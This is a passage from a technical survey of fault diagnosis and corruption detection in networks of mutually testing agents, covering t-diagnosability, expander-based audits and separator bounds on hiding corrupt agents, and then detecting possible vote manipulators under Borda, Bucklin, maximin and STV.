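| B, D | A, C, E |
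| B, E | A, C, D |
| C, E | A, B, D |

The observer has solved this instance of the NP-hard problem but still can't identify any of the liars. Each agent is a liar in three of the five sets, so the reports don't make any agent more suspect than another. More computation wouldn't help, because the reports don't determine who is lying.

These reports require at least three liars. There are five pairs of neighbours and each agent belongs to only two of them, so two liars can account for at most four of the mutual accusations. An observer who had assumed at most two liars would know from the reports that this was wrong.

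When there really are at most two liars, the reports in the same ring always identify them. Suppose A and C are the liars. They make four reports between them, so they have 16 possible combinations of answers. Whichever they choose, D and E vouch for each other, so D and E are either both honest or both liars. If both were liars, A, B and C would all have to be honest. But B accuses A and C, so this is impossible. D and E must be honest, so A and C, whom they accuse, are liars. Only liars have tested B, but A and C are already two liars, so B is honest.

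The result can be badly wrong if the assumed limit on the number of liars is false. Suppose A, B and C are all liars. They vouch for one another, and A accuses E while C accuses D. D and E truthfully accuse C and A and vouch for each other. An observer who assumes at most two liars will conclude that D and E are the liars, and the reports will not reveal the error. Liars may also escape by creating doubt, without framing anyone. One question in research on audit networks is how few corrupt agents it takes to hide every agent's status.

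### Networks that always expose up to t liars

A network is *t-diagnosable* if, whenever it has at most t liars, the reports are consistent with only one set of t or fewer liars. The five-agent ring with tests in both directions is 2-diagnosable. Preparata and colleagues proved that every t-diagnosable network satisfies two conditions.

The network must have at least 2t + 1 agents. With only 2t, the agents could split into two camps of t, in which everyone vouches for their own camp and accuses the other. The reports would be the same whichever camp was lying, so adding tests between the same agents wouldn't help.

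At least t others must also test each agent. Suppose fewer than t agents test u and all of them are liars, so no honest agent tests u. If u is also a liar, there are still at most t liars, and u can make the same reports it would make if it were honest. The observer therefore can't tell whether u is a liar.

*Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems* (Hakimi and Amin, 1974) proved that these two conditions are enough if no two agents test each other. It also gave a general condition for networks with mutual testing, where the first two may not be enough. Suppose A, B and C test only one another in a larger network, so that each has two testers. If C is a liar and A and B accuse each other, the observer can't tell whether A or B is the second liar.

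In general, two sets of liars can produce the same reports exactly when no agent outside both sets tests an agent that belongs to only one of them. Such a test would rule out one of the sets, because the tester is honest under both and would accuse the agent under one and vouch for it under the other. In the example, the sets are {A, C} and {B, C}, and no agent outside them tests A or B.

If everyone tests everyone else, finding the liars is simple. At least t + 1 agents are honest and vouch for one another, so the observer can look for a loop of t + 1 agents in which each vouches for the next. If one of them were a liar, the agent vouching for it would also be a liar, and so on around the loop, giving more than the maximum of t liars. All the agents in the loop are therefore honest, and their reports show which of the others are liars.

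Having 1,000 agents all test one another takes 999,000 tests, but a network that can always expose ten liars needs only 10,000. One such network is a ring in which each agent tests the next ten.

In these sparser networks, the observer can use an algorithm whose running time grows as n^2.5, where n is the number of agents. Dahbura and Masson (1984), in *An O(n^2.5) Fault Identification Algorithm for Diagnosable Systems*, derived it from special properties of vertex covers and matchings in t-diagnosable networks. A *matching* is a set of links with no agent in common. If each link joins two agents who can't both be honest, each link in a matching includes a different liar, so there are at least as many liars as links in the matching. Efficient algorithms can find the largest matching in any graph, but in general the smallest vertex cover may be larger. For example, the largest matching among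 the five mutual accusers has two links, but at least three of them must be liars.

For 1,000 agents, n^2.5 is about 32 million. Sullivan's (1988) algorithm, from *A O(t³+|E|) fault identification algorithm for diagnosable systems*, is much faster when t is small. Its running time grows as t³ plus the number of tests, which is 11,000 for ten liars and 10,000 tests. Both figures ignore constant factors.

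Before any agent makes a report, the designer of a network can also efficiently compute the largest number of liars that can always be identified from the reports. Sullivan's Yale thesis, *Complexity of system-level fault diagnosis and diagnosability*, contains the first polynomial-time algorithm for computing this number, which is the largest t for which the network is t-diagnosable.

These results are consistent with the NP-hardness of finding the smallest set of liars. In the hardness proof, the network can have any shape, and many sets of liars may fit the reports. In a t-diagnosable network with at most t liars, the pattern of who tests whom ensures that only one set of at most t liars fits the reports.

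An observer who accepts a little doubt needs fewer tests. In a *t/t-diagnosable* network, the observer can narrow the liars down to a group of at most t agents, which may include an honest one. Thulasiraman, Das and colleagues report in *Correct Diagnosis of Almost All Faulty Units in a Multiprocessor System* that at most one agent's status remains in doubt and that the observer can tell which agent it is. According to Das and colleagues, such networks need only about half as many tests as full certainty requires. For 1,000 agents and at most nine liars, 5,000 tests are enough instead of 9,000.

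### Branching on each accusation

Few liars can make the problem manageable even in a network with no guarantee. Suppose the observer wants to know whether at most k liars could explain the reports. Two agents are in dispute if either accuses the other, and every dispute involves at least one liar. The observer can use this to search:

1. Pick a dispute in which neither agent is marked as a liar.
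2. Split the search into two branches, and mark a different one of the two agents in each.
3. Within each branch, also mark everyone who vouches for a marked agent, directly or through others.
4. Abandon a branch if it has more than k marked agents. Otherwise, continue until no two unmarked agents are in dispute.

A branch that finishes without exceeding k gives a consistent set of liars. Each split marks at least one new agent, so a branch can contain at most k splits, and the search ends with at most 2^k branches. If k is ten, that is at most 1,024 branches, however many agents there are. More agents usually mean more reports to read, but this only increases the time spent on each branch. With 10,000 reports, the whole search takes about 20 million steps. Trying every group of ten out of 1,000 agents would require checking about 2.6 × 10²³ groups.

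The search can also identify liars when several explanations fit. Every consistent set of at most k liars contains the set found by some successful branch, so an agent marked in every successful branch must be a liar if there really are at most k liars. For the five mutual accusers with k = 3, the successful branches include all five sets in the table. No agent appears in all of them, so the search can't identify any particular agent as a liar.

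The observer can shorten the search by first looking for agents with more than k disputes. If such an agent were honest, everyone in dispute with it would be a liar, which would exceed the limit of k liars. The agent must therefore be a liar, and the observer can remove it. Everyone left has at most k disputes, so k liars can account for at most k² disputes. With a limit of ten, if more than 100 disputes remain, there must be more than ten liars.

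This doesn't make the general problem easy, because the maximum number of branches doubles with each additional liar. It is about a million for twenty liars and about a trillion for forty. If a tenth of the agents in a network of 1,000 are liars, the maximum is 2^100, or about 10³⁰.

### Removing liars one at a time

Sometimes the observer can find the liars in stages. If the reports always identify at least one liar, the observer can replace that agent, run the tests again and continue until no liars are left. Preparata and colleagues call a network *sequentially t-diagnosable* if this works whenever there are at most t liars.

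Suppose five agents form a one-way ring in which A tests B, B tests C, and so on, with E testing A. E accuses A, A accuses B, and the others each vouch for the agent they test. If there are at most two liars, A must be one of them. If A were honest, B and E would be liars, and so would D for vouching for E, making at least three. But the observer can't tell from the reports whether B is also a liar, because only A has tested it. The observer can replace A with an honest agent and have that agent test B.

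This approach can save a lot of tests. Preparata and colleagues designed a network in which n agents need only n + 2t − 2 tests. For 1,000 agents and ten liars, this is 1,018, compared with 10,000 for finding all the liars at once. The agents form a one-way ring, and extra tests give one of them, which we can call the defendant, a total of 2t − 1 testers. The observer counts the accusations:

- If more than t testers accuse the defendant, it is a liar, since otherwise all its accusers would be liars.
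- If fewer than t accuse it, at least t vouch for it. It must be honest, since otherwise there would be at least t + 1 liars.
- If exactly t accuse it, the defendant and its testers include exactly t liars whether or not the defendant is one of them. Everyone else is therefore honest.

If the defendant is a liar, the observer has found one. Otherwise, the observer knows at least one honest agent and can follow the ring from there. Every agent reached before the first accusation is honest, and the agent accused is a liar. If there is no accusation, there are no liars.

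A plain one-way ring can also work if it is long enough. In a ring of 1,000 agents with between one and 61 liars, the reports always identify at least one liar, by Preparata and colleagues' bound. The reports are certain to identify all the liars at once only when there is at most one liar, because each agent has a single tester.

Deciding whether an arbitrary network has this property, sequential t-diagnosability, is hard. Raghavan and Tripathi (1991) proved in *Sequential diagnosability is co-NP complete* that the problem is coNP-complete. To show that a network lacks the property, it is enough to give one pattern of reports and at most t + 1 possible sets of liars that each fit the pattern, with no agent belonging to all of the sets. There may be no short proof that a network has the property. A designer can avoid this difficulty by choosing a network that comes with a proof, such as the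 one with the defendant.

### Checking one particular set of liars

A network is t-diagnosable only if the reports would expose every possible group of up to t liars, so one agent with few testers can limit t for the whole network. If an agent has only two testers, t can't exceed 2, even if the reports would expose most larger groups. *A Generalized Theory for System Level Diagnosis* (Somani, Agarwal and Avis, 1987) therefore considers fault sets individually and gives conditions under which the reports uniquely identify a given set, whatever its size.

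This more precise approach makes diagnosis harder. Somani, Agarwal and Avis (1989), in *On the complexity of single fault set diagnosability and diagnosis problems*, proved that diagnosis for single fault sets is coNP-complete, whereas diagnosis takes polynomial time when the number of faults is guaranteed to be at most t. As with sequential diagnosis, a sceptic can refute a claimed diagnosis with a counterexample, here another set of liars that also fits the reports.

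Diagnosability concerns what a network can reveal before any reports come in. In the PMC model, single-fault-set diagnosability has a polynomial-time algorithm, and *On single-fault set diagnosability in the PMC model* (Stephens and Raghavan, 1993) reduced its running time from n^3.5 to n^2.5. Somani and his co-authors found that the same problem is coNP-complete under *asymmetric invalidation*, even though that model gives liars less freedom than the PMC model does. Under asymmetric invalidation, even a faulty tester always accuses a faulty agent, so liars can't vouch for one another and the model doesn't cover conspiracies.

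### Working without a referee

The methods above assume that a trustworthy observer receives every report. In a network without one, each honest agent must identify the liars itself, using information that may have passed through liars. *Diagnosis in a Network of Processors* (Thulasiraman and Su) describes an algorithm called NEW_SELF, in which each agent accepts information only from neighbours it has tested and found honest. Honest agents always recognise liars in this model, so every report an honest agent accepts has passed only through other honest agents.

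This takes at least t + 1 testers for each agent, one more than an outside observer needs. If an honest agent had only t testers, all of the testers could be liars, and no other honest agent would then accept its reports, even if they were all true.

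## Audit networks where detection is easy and hiding is hard

To identify every liar, each agent needs at least as many testers as there are liars, so exposing all 4,000 liars among 10,000 agents takes at least 40 million tests. In *Distributed Corruption Detection in Networks*, Alon, Mossel and Pemantle (2020) asked how much testing an observer needs to classify most of the agents. Examples in an earlier version, *Corruption Detection on Networks* (2018), include government agencies, EU banks and a region's hospitals.

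The model is still mutual testing, but with different terms. The observer is a central agency that reads every report, the tests are audits, and the liars are *corrupt* agents, who may coordinate. Honest agents outnumber corrupt ones. Linked agents audit each other.

### Groups that vouch for one another

As in the ring of five accusers, two linked agents who vouch for each other are either both honest or both corrupt. The agency can therefore ignore all other links. The remaining links divide the agents into connected groups, each wholly honest or wholly corrupt. If one group contains more than half of all agents, it must be honest, because there aren't enough corrupt agents to fill it.

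Corrupt agents can form groups of their own, but they can't join an honest group, because its members would accuse them. Whether the honest agents form one large group or many small ones depends on the network. Alon and colleagues show that they form a large one if the network is a good *expander*, meaning that no sizeable part of it is poorly connected to the rest. For n agents and a small number δ, their earlier version requires that:

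- any set of at most 2δn agents has more neighbours outside the set than it has members;
- any set of at least δn agents has a link to any other set of at least n/4 agents.

For example, let n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, and suppose that more than 5,100 agents are honest. Then one honest group has more than 5,000 members. Otherwise, every honest group would leave out more than 100 honest agents, and we could split the honest groups into two sets of at least 100 agents each. The larger set would have more than 2,500 agents, so the second condition guarantees a link between the sets. But two linked honest agents vouch for each other and so belong to the same group, a contradiction. The agency can recognise the large group by its size and believe its reports about its neighbours. Fewer than 100 agents have no neighbour in the group, so the agency classifies more than 99% of the network.

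An expander can be sparse. Alon and colleagues prove that in the best expanders with d links per agent, where d is at least 100, the number of unclassified honest agents and the number of unclassified corrupt agents are each at most 32/d times the total number of corrupt agents. If 4,000 of 10,000 agents are corrupt and each agent has 1,000 links, the agency leaves at most 128 honest and 128 corrupt agents unclassified. This takes 10 million audits, a quarter of the minimum for identifying everyone.

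A ring is a very poor expander, since 200 consecutive agents have only two neighbours outside the group. In a square grid, a 14 by 14 block contains 196 agents but has only 56 neighbours. In large networks like these, a small fraction of corrupt agents can prevent the agency from identifying any honest agent.

### The fewest corrupt agents that hide everyone

Most real audit networks are neither excellent expanders nor rings, and an agency can rarely redesign them. *Being Corrupt Requires Being Clever, But Detecting Corruption Doesn't* (Jin, Mossel and Ramnarayan, 2019) therefore takes an arbitrary network G and gives the agency the smaller task of finding one honest agent. The agency can then trust that agent's reports and give more weight to that agent's opinions.

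For a network G, m(G) is the smallest number b such that b corrupt agents, with well-chosen positions and reports, can put every agent under suspicion. An agent is under suspicion if it belongs to some set of at most b agents that could be the corrupt ones, given all the reports. m(G) is at most about half the number of agents, because a corrupt half can mirror the reports of the honest half.

In a star, where a hub audits at least four outer agents and they audit only the hub, m(G) is 2. The corrupt party takes the hub and one outer agent. It has the hub accuse every outer agent, and has the corrupt outer agent accuse the hub, as the truthful ones do. An agency that allows for two corrupt agents knows the hub is one of them, but any outer agent could be the other.

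This strategy works in other networks too. The corrupt party looks for a *separator*, a set of agents whose removal breaks the network into small pieces. It corrupts the separator and one of the largest pieces. The separator accuses everyone. Members of the corrupt piece vouch for one another and accuse the separator, just as members of the honest pieces do, so the agency can't tell which piece is corrupt.

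Suppose 16 agents are numbered in order around a ring, and agents 4, 8, 12 and 16 are corrupt. These four divide the others into four groups of three. The corrupt party also controls one of those groups, agents 1, 2 and 3. All four groups make the same kinds of reports, and the total would be seven corrupt agents whichever group was corrupt. The agency therefore can't identify any of the nine honest agents.

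Let S(k) be the size of the smallest separator that leaves no piece with more than k agents. Jin and colleagues prove that

½ min (S(k) + k) ≤ m(G) ≤ min (S(k) + k),

where the minimum is over all values of k. The upper bound is the cost of the separator strategy. For the ring of 16, the minimum is 4 + 3 = 7, so m(G) is between 4 and 7.

### Finding an honest agent in linear time

The agency's method is very simple:

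1. Find two linked agents who don't both vouch for each other, and delete both.
2. Repeat until all remaining linked agents vouch for each other.
3. Declare the largest remaining connected group honest.

Each deleted pair contains at least one corrupt agent, so the method deletes at most one honest agent for each corrupt one.

Suppose there are b corrupt agents, and the method deletes i pairs and leaves a largest group of k agents. At most b − i corrupt agents remain. The 2i deleted agents are a separator that leaves no piece larger than k, so the upper bound above gives

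m(G) ≤ 2i + k.

If b is at most m(G)/2, then b ≤ i + k/2. So at most k/2 corrupt agents remain, which is too few to fill a group of k. Everyone in the group has the same type, so they are all honest.

Suppose only agents 5 and 11 in the ring of 16 are corrupt. The method might delete 4 with 5, and 10 with 11. This leaves agents 6 to 9 in one group and the remaining eight agents in another, and the agency correctly declares the group of eight honest. The result doesn't depend on what agents 5 and 11 report, because their honest neighbours accuse them.

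The running time is proportional to the number of links, and the agency doesn't need to know b or m(G). Jin and colleagues extend the method to one-way audits. They consider these more realistic because the FBI can probably audit the Cambridge police, but not the other way around. In this version, the agency deletes each accuser along with the agent it accuses, then picks the remaining agent with the most direct and indirect endorsers.

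### Rings and complete graphs

The separator bounds show how much m(G) depends on the network. In a ring of n agents, removing s evenly spaced agents leaves pieces of about n/s − 1 agents each, so about s + n/s − 1 agents are enough to hide everyone. This number is smallest when s is the square root of n. For 10,000 agents, the minimum is 100 + 99 = 199, so m(G) is between 100 and 199, or at most 2% of the agents.

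A *complete graph*, in which everyone audits everyone else, has no useful separator because removing any number of agents leaves the rest connected. S(k) + k is therefore always at least n. With 10,000 agents, the lower bound gives m(G) ≥ 5,000. Corrupting half the agents is always enough, so m(G) is exactly 5,000.

The general guarantee covers only m(G)/2 corrupt agents, or 2,500 in this case. But in a complete graph, the deletion method works for any corrupt minority. Every honest agent accuses every corrupt one, so the method can't stop while both types remain. Each deletion removes at most one honest agent for each corrupt one, and honest agents start in the majority, so only honest agents are left.

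An expander with 100 links per agent can do as well as the complete graph while using only about 1% as many links. By Alon and colleagues' theorem, the agency can always identify some honest agents in such a network if most agents are honest, so m(G) is again 5,000.

| Network of 10,000 agents | Links | m(G) | A linear-time method works for at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 10,000 | 100 to 199 | 50 corrupt agents |
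| Expander, 100 links each | 500,000 | 5,000 | 4,399 corrupt agents |
| Complete graph | 49,995,000 | 5,000 | 4,999 corrupt agents |

A grid of 100 by 100 agents falls between the ring and the expander. Corrupting four rows, four columns and one of the largest blocks between them takes 1,184 agents, so m(G) is at most 1,184.

### Why a cheap hiding strategy can be hard to find

It is obvious where to put corrupt agents in a ring, but in an irregular network a corrupt party has to search for a good separator. Jin and colleagues prove that approximating m(G) within any constant factor is NP-hard if the Small Set Expansion Hypothesis is true. If P ≠ NP as well, no polynomial-time method can always find a set of, say, at most 100 × m(G) agents whose corruption would hide everyone.

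The hypothesis is about finding close-knit groups in a network where everyone has the same number of links. The *expansion* of a group is the fraction of its members' links that lead outside it. For any small number η, the hypothesis says there is some fraction δ for which it is NP-hard to distinguish between two cases:

- Some group containing a fraction δ of the network has expansion at most η.
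- Every group of that size has expansion at least 1 − η.

With η = 0.01, for instance, either some group keeps 99% of its links inside, or every group of that size sends at least 99% of its links outside. These cases are nearly opposite, but under the hypothesis, no efficient algorithm can always tell them apart unless P = NP.

The proof uses an equivalent version of the hypothesis with two cases. In one, the network divides into 1/ε equal parts with few links between them. In the other, splitting the network into two large parts always cuts a fraction of the links that is at least a constant times √ε. The proof turns this network into an audit network by making every link an agent and replacing every original node with several agents. Each link-agent and the agents that replace the two ends of its link audit one another.

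If the original network divides neatly, the corrupt party can hide everyone by taking one whole part and the link-agents between the parts, which together make up at most a fraction 2ε of all agents. If the network doesn't divide neatly, hiding everyone requires taking more than a fraction of about ε^0.51. The ratio of the second fraction to the first grows without limit as ε shrinks, and is around 45 when ε = 0.0001, ignoring constant factors. A method that estimated m(G) within a constant factor could therefore tell the two cases apart for a small enough ε.

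### Is the hypothesis true?

Prasad Raghavendra and David Steurer proposed the hypothesis in 2010, and it remains unproven. It implies the better-known Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns colouring a network when each link has a rule that determines the colour of one end from the colour of the other. The conjecture is, roughly, that it is NP-hard to distinguish networks where some colouring satisfies almost all the rules from networks where every colouring breaks almost all of them.

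The Small Set Expansion Hypothesis implies the Unique Games Conjecture, but the reverse isn't known to hold, so evidence for the conjecture supports the hypothesis only indirectly. *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) reports that four papers together got theorists halfway to a proof of the conjecture and persuaded Boaz Barak, previously a prominent doubter, that there was very strong evidence for it. OpenAI has since claimed a proof, but *Graph Partitioning with Demands* (2026) doesn't treat the conjecture as established, because the computer-checked version of the proof has an admitted gap. Even a complete proof would leave the hypothesis open, and *Flows in High Degree Places* (November 2026) still assumes it.

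A problem can also be NP-hard without requiring fully exponential time. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes that a subexponential algorithm exists for the Unique Games problem, although nobody has found a polynomial-time one.

The protection against corrupt parties depends heavily on the hypothesis. Jin and colleagues prove, without assuming it, that computing the exact minimum of S(k) + k is NP-hard. But this minimum can be up to twice m(G), so, as they point out, the result doesn't show that m(G) itself is hard to compute.

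### How close a corrupt party can get

Even if the hypothesis is true, a corrupt party can use a polynomial-time method from Jin and colleagues that hides everyone using at most a constant times log n times m(G) agents. For each k from 1 to n, the method runs a known algorithm to find a fairly small separator that leaves pieces of about k agents or fewer. It then picks the separator and piece that together contain the fewest agents.

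The natural logarithm of 10,000 is about 9, and that of a billion is about 21, so the extra cost grows slowly. This weakens the protection considerably, because a party that can afford ten or twenty times the minimum may not need to solve the hard problem. The unstated constant could make the real cost higher, however.

The hardness also has a limited effect on how many agents the corrupt party needs. In the networks used in the proof, m(G) is a fixed fraction of all agents. If that fraction is 1%, the party can hide everyone without searching by corrupting an arbitrary half of the network, which is 50 times m(G).

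The agency can use the same approximation method to estimate how vulnerable its network is. It needs an estimate because m(G) is as hard for the agency to compute as for the corrupt party.

### Does detecting corruption really not require being clever?

The deletion method is simple enough for a clerk to carry out by hand, as the title of Jin and colleagues' paper suggests. But its guarantee covers only up to m(G)/2 corrupt agents, and an agency that can't compute m(G) may not know whether the guarantee applies.

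A limit on the number of corrupt agents is more useful here. If the agency knows there are at most b, it can trust the largest group whenever that group has more than b − i members. If it knows only that most agents are honest, it can trust any group with more than half of the agents left after the deletions. In the ring of 16, the group of eight meets this condition because 12 agents remain.

When the number of corrupt agents is above m(G)/2 but below m(G), the reports always contain enough information to identify at least one honest agent, by the definition of m(G). The agency could find one by checking every possible set of corrupt agents, but this takes exponential time. Jin and colleagues conjecture that the problem is NP-hard. If they are right, detection is also computationally hard in this range for some networks, though not for the complete graph.

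Alon and colleagues prove that, even on expanders, it is NP-hard to decide whether the reports are consistent with an honest majority. The problem stays hard when the only alternative is that every consistent set of honest agents falls short of half by a fixed percentage of the network. This explains why their method takes exponential time when the honest majority is very narrow. However, it doesn't prove that the problem is hard for an agency with a guaranteed honest majority. The networks in the proof contain two large groups, and the smaller one can never be part of a majority, so an agency that knows there is an honest majority can tell immediately that the larger group is honest.

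The other half of the title, that being corrupt requires being clever, is true only of a party that wants to hide every honest agent using close to the fewest corrupt agents possible. A party with a more modest goal may not need to be clever. To keep one corrupt agent from being exposed, it can corrupt everyone who audits that agent and have the agent itself report truthfully. In an expander with 100 links per agent, this takes 101 corrupt agents and requires no search, even though hiding every honest agent would require corrupting half the network.

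### Mistaken audits and a corrupt centre

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that corruption is common in real networks and that even one honest agent is often hard to identify. One reason is that honest auditors make mistakes. In the deletion method, a single false accusation between two honest agents removes both, so it is no longer true that every deleted pair contains a corrupt agent.

Repeating audits can reduce errors. If an honest auditor is wrong 10% of the time, independently for each audit, the majority of five audits is wrong less than 1% of the time. *Noisy Corruption Detection* (Alweiss, 2019) studies how many audits are needed in networks where each agent has a fixed number of links. If honest agents have a clear majority and the network is a strong expander, a constant number of audits per link is enough to classify most agents. If the two sides are almost equal, the number per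 link has to grow with log n. With fewer audits, too many agents would have reports no better than coin tosses, and these agents could decide which side has the majority.

Alweiss's method for a clear majority takes exponential time, though he conjectures a fast one exists. In networks with even stronger expansion, the agency can classify each agent by the majority of its neighbours' reports. All of this assumes errors are independent, so repeating audits won't help against an agent that behaves well whenever someone audits it.

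The central agency could also be corrupt, or fail to receive some of the reports. Alon and colleagues show that in an expander the honest agents don't need the agency if, as in NEW_SELF, each believes only neighbours it has found to be honest. This can work even when most agents are corrupt. For example, if each agent has 1,000 links and 20% of agents are honest, at least a third of the honest agents can each correctly classify over 93% of the network. An outside agency couldn't do this, because a corrupt group could tell it an equally consistent story, whereas an honest agent knows that it is honest itself.

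Finally, real networks may have a very low m(G), or leave their most important members unaudited. Jin and colleagues imagine a corrupt triangle of "President", "Congress" and "Houses" that nobody outside it can audit. A high m(G) wouldn't solve this problem, because it guarantees only that the agency can find an honest agent somewhere, and that agent may be unable to audit any of the three.

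## Detecting insincere votes after an election

Honest agents in the audit models can test one another, but voters can't, because a ballot reports preferences that only the voter knows. Voters sometimes have a reason to misreport them. For example, someone whose favourite has no chance may vote for the more acceptable of the two front-runners. Voting theorists call this *manipulation*, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that it is very hard to prevent. If there are at least three candidates, and any candidate whom everybody ranks first is sure to win, then either the same voter's favourite always wins or some voter can sometimes get a better result by voting insincerely.

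No reasonable voting rule prevents all manipulation, so Dey, Misra and Narahari asked in *Detecting Possible Manipulators in Elections* (2015) whether an observer could detect it afterwards.

### What makes a voter a possible manipulator

The observer has all the ballots, each of which ranks every candidate, and knows that candidate x won. The observer suspects a certain group of voters and assumes that everyone else voted sincerely. The suspects are *possible manipulators* if there is another candidate y, and a ranking for each suspect, such that:

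- every suspect's ranking puts x above y;
- y would have won if the suspects had cast these rankings.

These rankings could be the suspects' true preferences, in which case their insincere ballots replaced y with a winner they all like better. Unlike the audit models, this definition partly accounts for motive, since a false ballot counts only if it changed the result in the suspects' favour.

Suppose five voters choose among x, y and z by plurality, where each voter's first choice gets one point. Two voters back x and two back y. The suspect votes for x, who wins by 3 to 2. But the suspect's true order could be z, x, y:

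| | x | y | z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballots as cast | 3 | 2 | 0 | x |
| Suspect votes for z | 2 | 2 | 1 | y, if ties between x and y go to y |

The suspect prefers x to y, so voting for x instead of z would have helped the suspect, who is therefore a possible manipulator. But an honest supporter of x would have cast the same vote, and the test also flags the other two voters who backed x, since either of them could secretly prefer z.

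The test clears both of y's voters. If one of them really preferred x to y, a sincere vote would have left y with only one point. If ties went to x instead, the test would clear all five voters individually, because x would still have won if any one of them had voted for z.

### Four versions of the question

Dey and colleagues define four problems that differ in what the observer knows. The *sincere winner* is the candidate who would have won if everyone had voted sincerely.

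| | Sincere winner known to be y | Sincere winner unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Suspects named | Are they possible manipulators against y? | Are they possible manipulators against anyone? |
| No suspects named | Is there a group of at most k possible manipulators against y? | Is there a group of at most k possible manipulators against anyone? |

An observer can sometimes know the sincere winner. Dey and colleagues give examples from sport, including badminton at the 2012 London Olympics, where teams were obviously losing on purpose and the organisers disqualified them.

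A fast method for checking whether suspects could have manipulated an election against a known sincere winner also works when the sincere winner is unknown, because the observer can try each losing candidate in turn. A fast method for the unknown case doesn't necessarily work when the sincere winner is known to be y. It may be hard to tell whether the suspects could have manipulated the election against y, even when they obviously could have done so against another candidate.

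A fast method for testing a named group can also be used to search for small groups by testing every possible one. With 1,000 voters, a computer can test all of the roughly 166 million groups of three, but there are far too many groups of ten to test, as in the search for liars.

The observer can't avoid this search by naming a very large group, because adding suspects to a group of possible manipulators can rule it out. In the plurality example, the suspect alone is a possible manipulator, but adding y's two voters rules the group out, because all three would have to prefer x to y, and then nobody would vote for y. Under all the common voting rules, the whole electorate can never be a group of possible manipulators.

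### Results for different voting rules

Dey and colleagues studied these rules:

- *Scoring rules* give a fixed number of points for each place on a ballot, and the candidate with the most points wins.
- *Borda* is the scoring rule that gives 0 points for last place, 1 for second-to-last, and so on up to m − 1 for first place among m candidates.
- *k-approval* is the scoring rule that gives one point for each of the top k places. Plurality is 1-approval.
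- *Maximin* compares candidates in pairs. A candidate's score is its margin in its worst pairing, which is negative if it loses, and the highest score wins.
- *Bucklin* finds, for each candidate, the smallest number b such that more than half of voters rank that candidate in their top b places. The candidate with the lowest b wins.
- *Single transferable vote* (STV) eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and passes each of those ballots to the next remaining candidate on it. This continues until one candidate is left.

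The table shows how hard it is to test a named group of suspects.

| Rule | One suspect | Several suspects, sincere winner unknown | Several suspects, sincere winner known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| k-approval | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Bucklin | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Scoring rules in general | Polynomial time | Open | Open |
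| Maximin | Polynomial time | Open | NP-complete for two or more |
| STV | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Even without named suspects, the observer can search in polynomial time for a group that may have voted insincerely under Borda and k-approval, whatever the limit on the group's size. Under Bucklin, Dey and colleagues' method runs in polynomial time only when that limit is a fixed number.

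Dey's 2016 doctoral thesis, *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice*, still listed the same entries as open. No answer appears to have been published since.

### Why detection is easy under Borda

To test whether the suspects are possible manipulators against y, the observer moves x to first place and y to second on each suspect's ballot, keeping the other candidates in the same order. The suspects are possible manipulators against y exactly when y wins the election with these changed ballots.

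Suppose there are four candidates, so a ballot gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. Two voters rank the candidates y, x, z, w. The suspect reports x, z, w, y.

| | x | y | z | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two other voters | 4 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Total with the suspect's reported ballot | 7 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Total with the ballot x, y, z, w | 7 | 8 | 3 | 0 |

Candidate x wins by one point with the ballots as cast, but y would win by one point with the rewritten ballot. The suspect may therefore have ranked y last to defeat y.

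One rewritten ballot per suspect is enough because no other allowed ranking would help y more against x. Any ranking that puts x above y gives x at least one more point than y, and the rewritten ballot gives x exactly one more. The rewriting also can't help z or w, since moving x and y to the top of a ballot can only push the others down. Both were already behind x in the real election, so if y overtakes x, y wins.

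The suspects are therefore possible manipulators against y if y's lead over x among the other voters is greater than the number of suspects. If the two numbers are equal, x and y tie. In the example, the lead is two points and there is one suspect.

The search for unnamed suspects is also simple. For each ballot, the observer calculates how much y would gain on x if that ballot were rewritten, which is the number of places by which the ballot ranks x above y, minus one. The observer then adds up the largest gains, using at most k ballots, and checks whether the total exceeds x's winning margin.

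For example, suppose x beats y by 59 points in an election with six candidates. A ballot that puts x first and y last has a gain of four, so 15 of these ballots are enough to change the winner. If 200 voters cast such ballots, the observer immediately knows that a group of 15 could have manipulated the election. But any 15 of the 200 could be that group, which gives about 1.5 × 10²² possible groups. All 200 may also have voted sincerely because they dislike y.

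The same method works for any scoring rule where the gap in points between first and second place is no larger than the gap between any other two neighbouring places. This includes k-approval when k is at least two, since first and second place then get the same number of points. Plurality doesn't meet the condition, but the observer can handle it by counting. No suspect's sincere vote can go to y, so the observer checks whether the suspects' votes could be spread over the other candidates without any candidate overtaking y.

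The Eurovision Song Contest's scale of 12, 10, 8, 7 and so on doesn't meet the condition either. First place is worth two points more than second, but lower down the gaps are one point. Putting x and y lower on a ballot could help y against x, but it would also give more points to other candidates, who might then beat them both. For one suspect, the observer can try every pair of neighbouring places for x and y, and put the strongest of the other candidates lowest. With several suspects, the observer has to balance the other candidates' points across all the suspects' ballots. Nobody seems to have found a fast general method for this or proved that there is none.

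### Bucklin and maximin

Under Bucklin, the observer can reduce the possible rankings to a manageable number. Suppose y would have won with a score of b. Dey and colleagues show that the observer only needs to consider rankings where y comes directly after x, and x is in first place or in place b − 1, b or b + 1. The result doesn't depend on who cast which ballot, so the observer only has to decide how many suspects use each of these four positions. For ten suspects, this gives at most 286 combinations for each value of b, compared with about a million if each suspect were assigned a position separately. For each combination, the observer fills the remaining top places with other candidates wherever this doesn't make y lose.

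Detection is harder under maximin because the observer may have to solve the manipulators' own problem. Deciding whether two or more voters can make a chosen candidate z win under maximin is NP-complete, and Dey and colleagues reduce this problem to detection. They add a candidate w, whom all the suspects rank first and who wins the election as cast. They also add three candidates who beat one another in a circle by large margins, so none of the three can win. One of these three also beats w, by a margin that depends on the suspects' ballots.

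If the suspects truly rank these three candidates above w, w's score falls just below the score z needs to win. Whether z would have won then depends on how the suspects truly rank the original candidates. The suspects are therefore possible manipulators against z exactly when the same number of voters could have made z win the original election.

### How one ballot can hide a hard problem under STV

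The proof for STV starts from *exact cover*, an NP-complete problem. The input is a list of items and a list of groups of three items each, and the question is whether some of the groups together contain every item exactly once. For example, if the items are the numbers 1 to 6 and the groups are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 4}, the first two groups are an exact cover.

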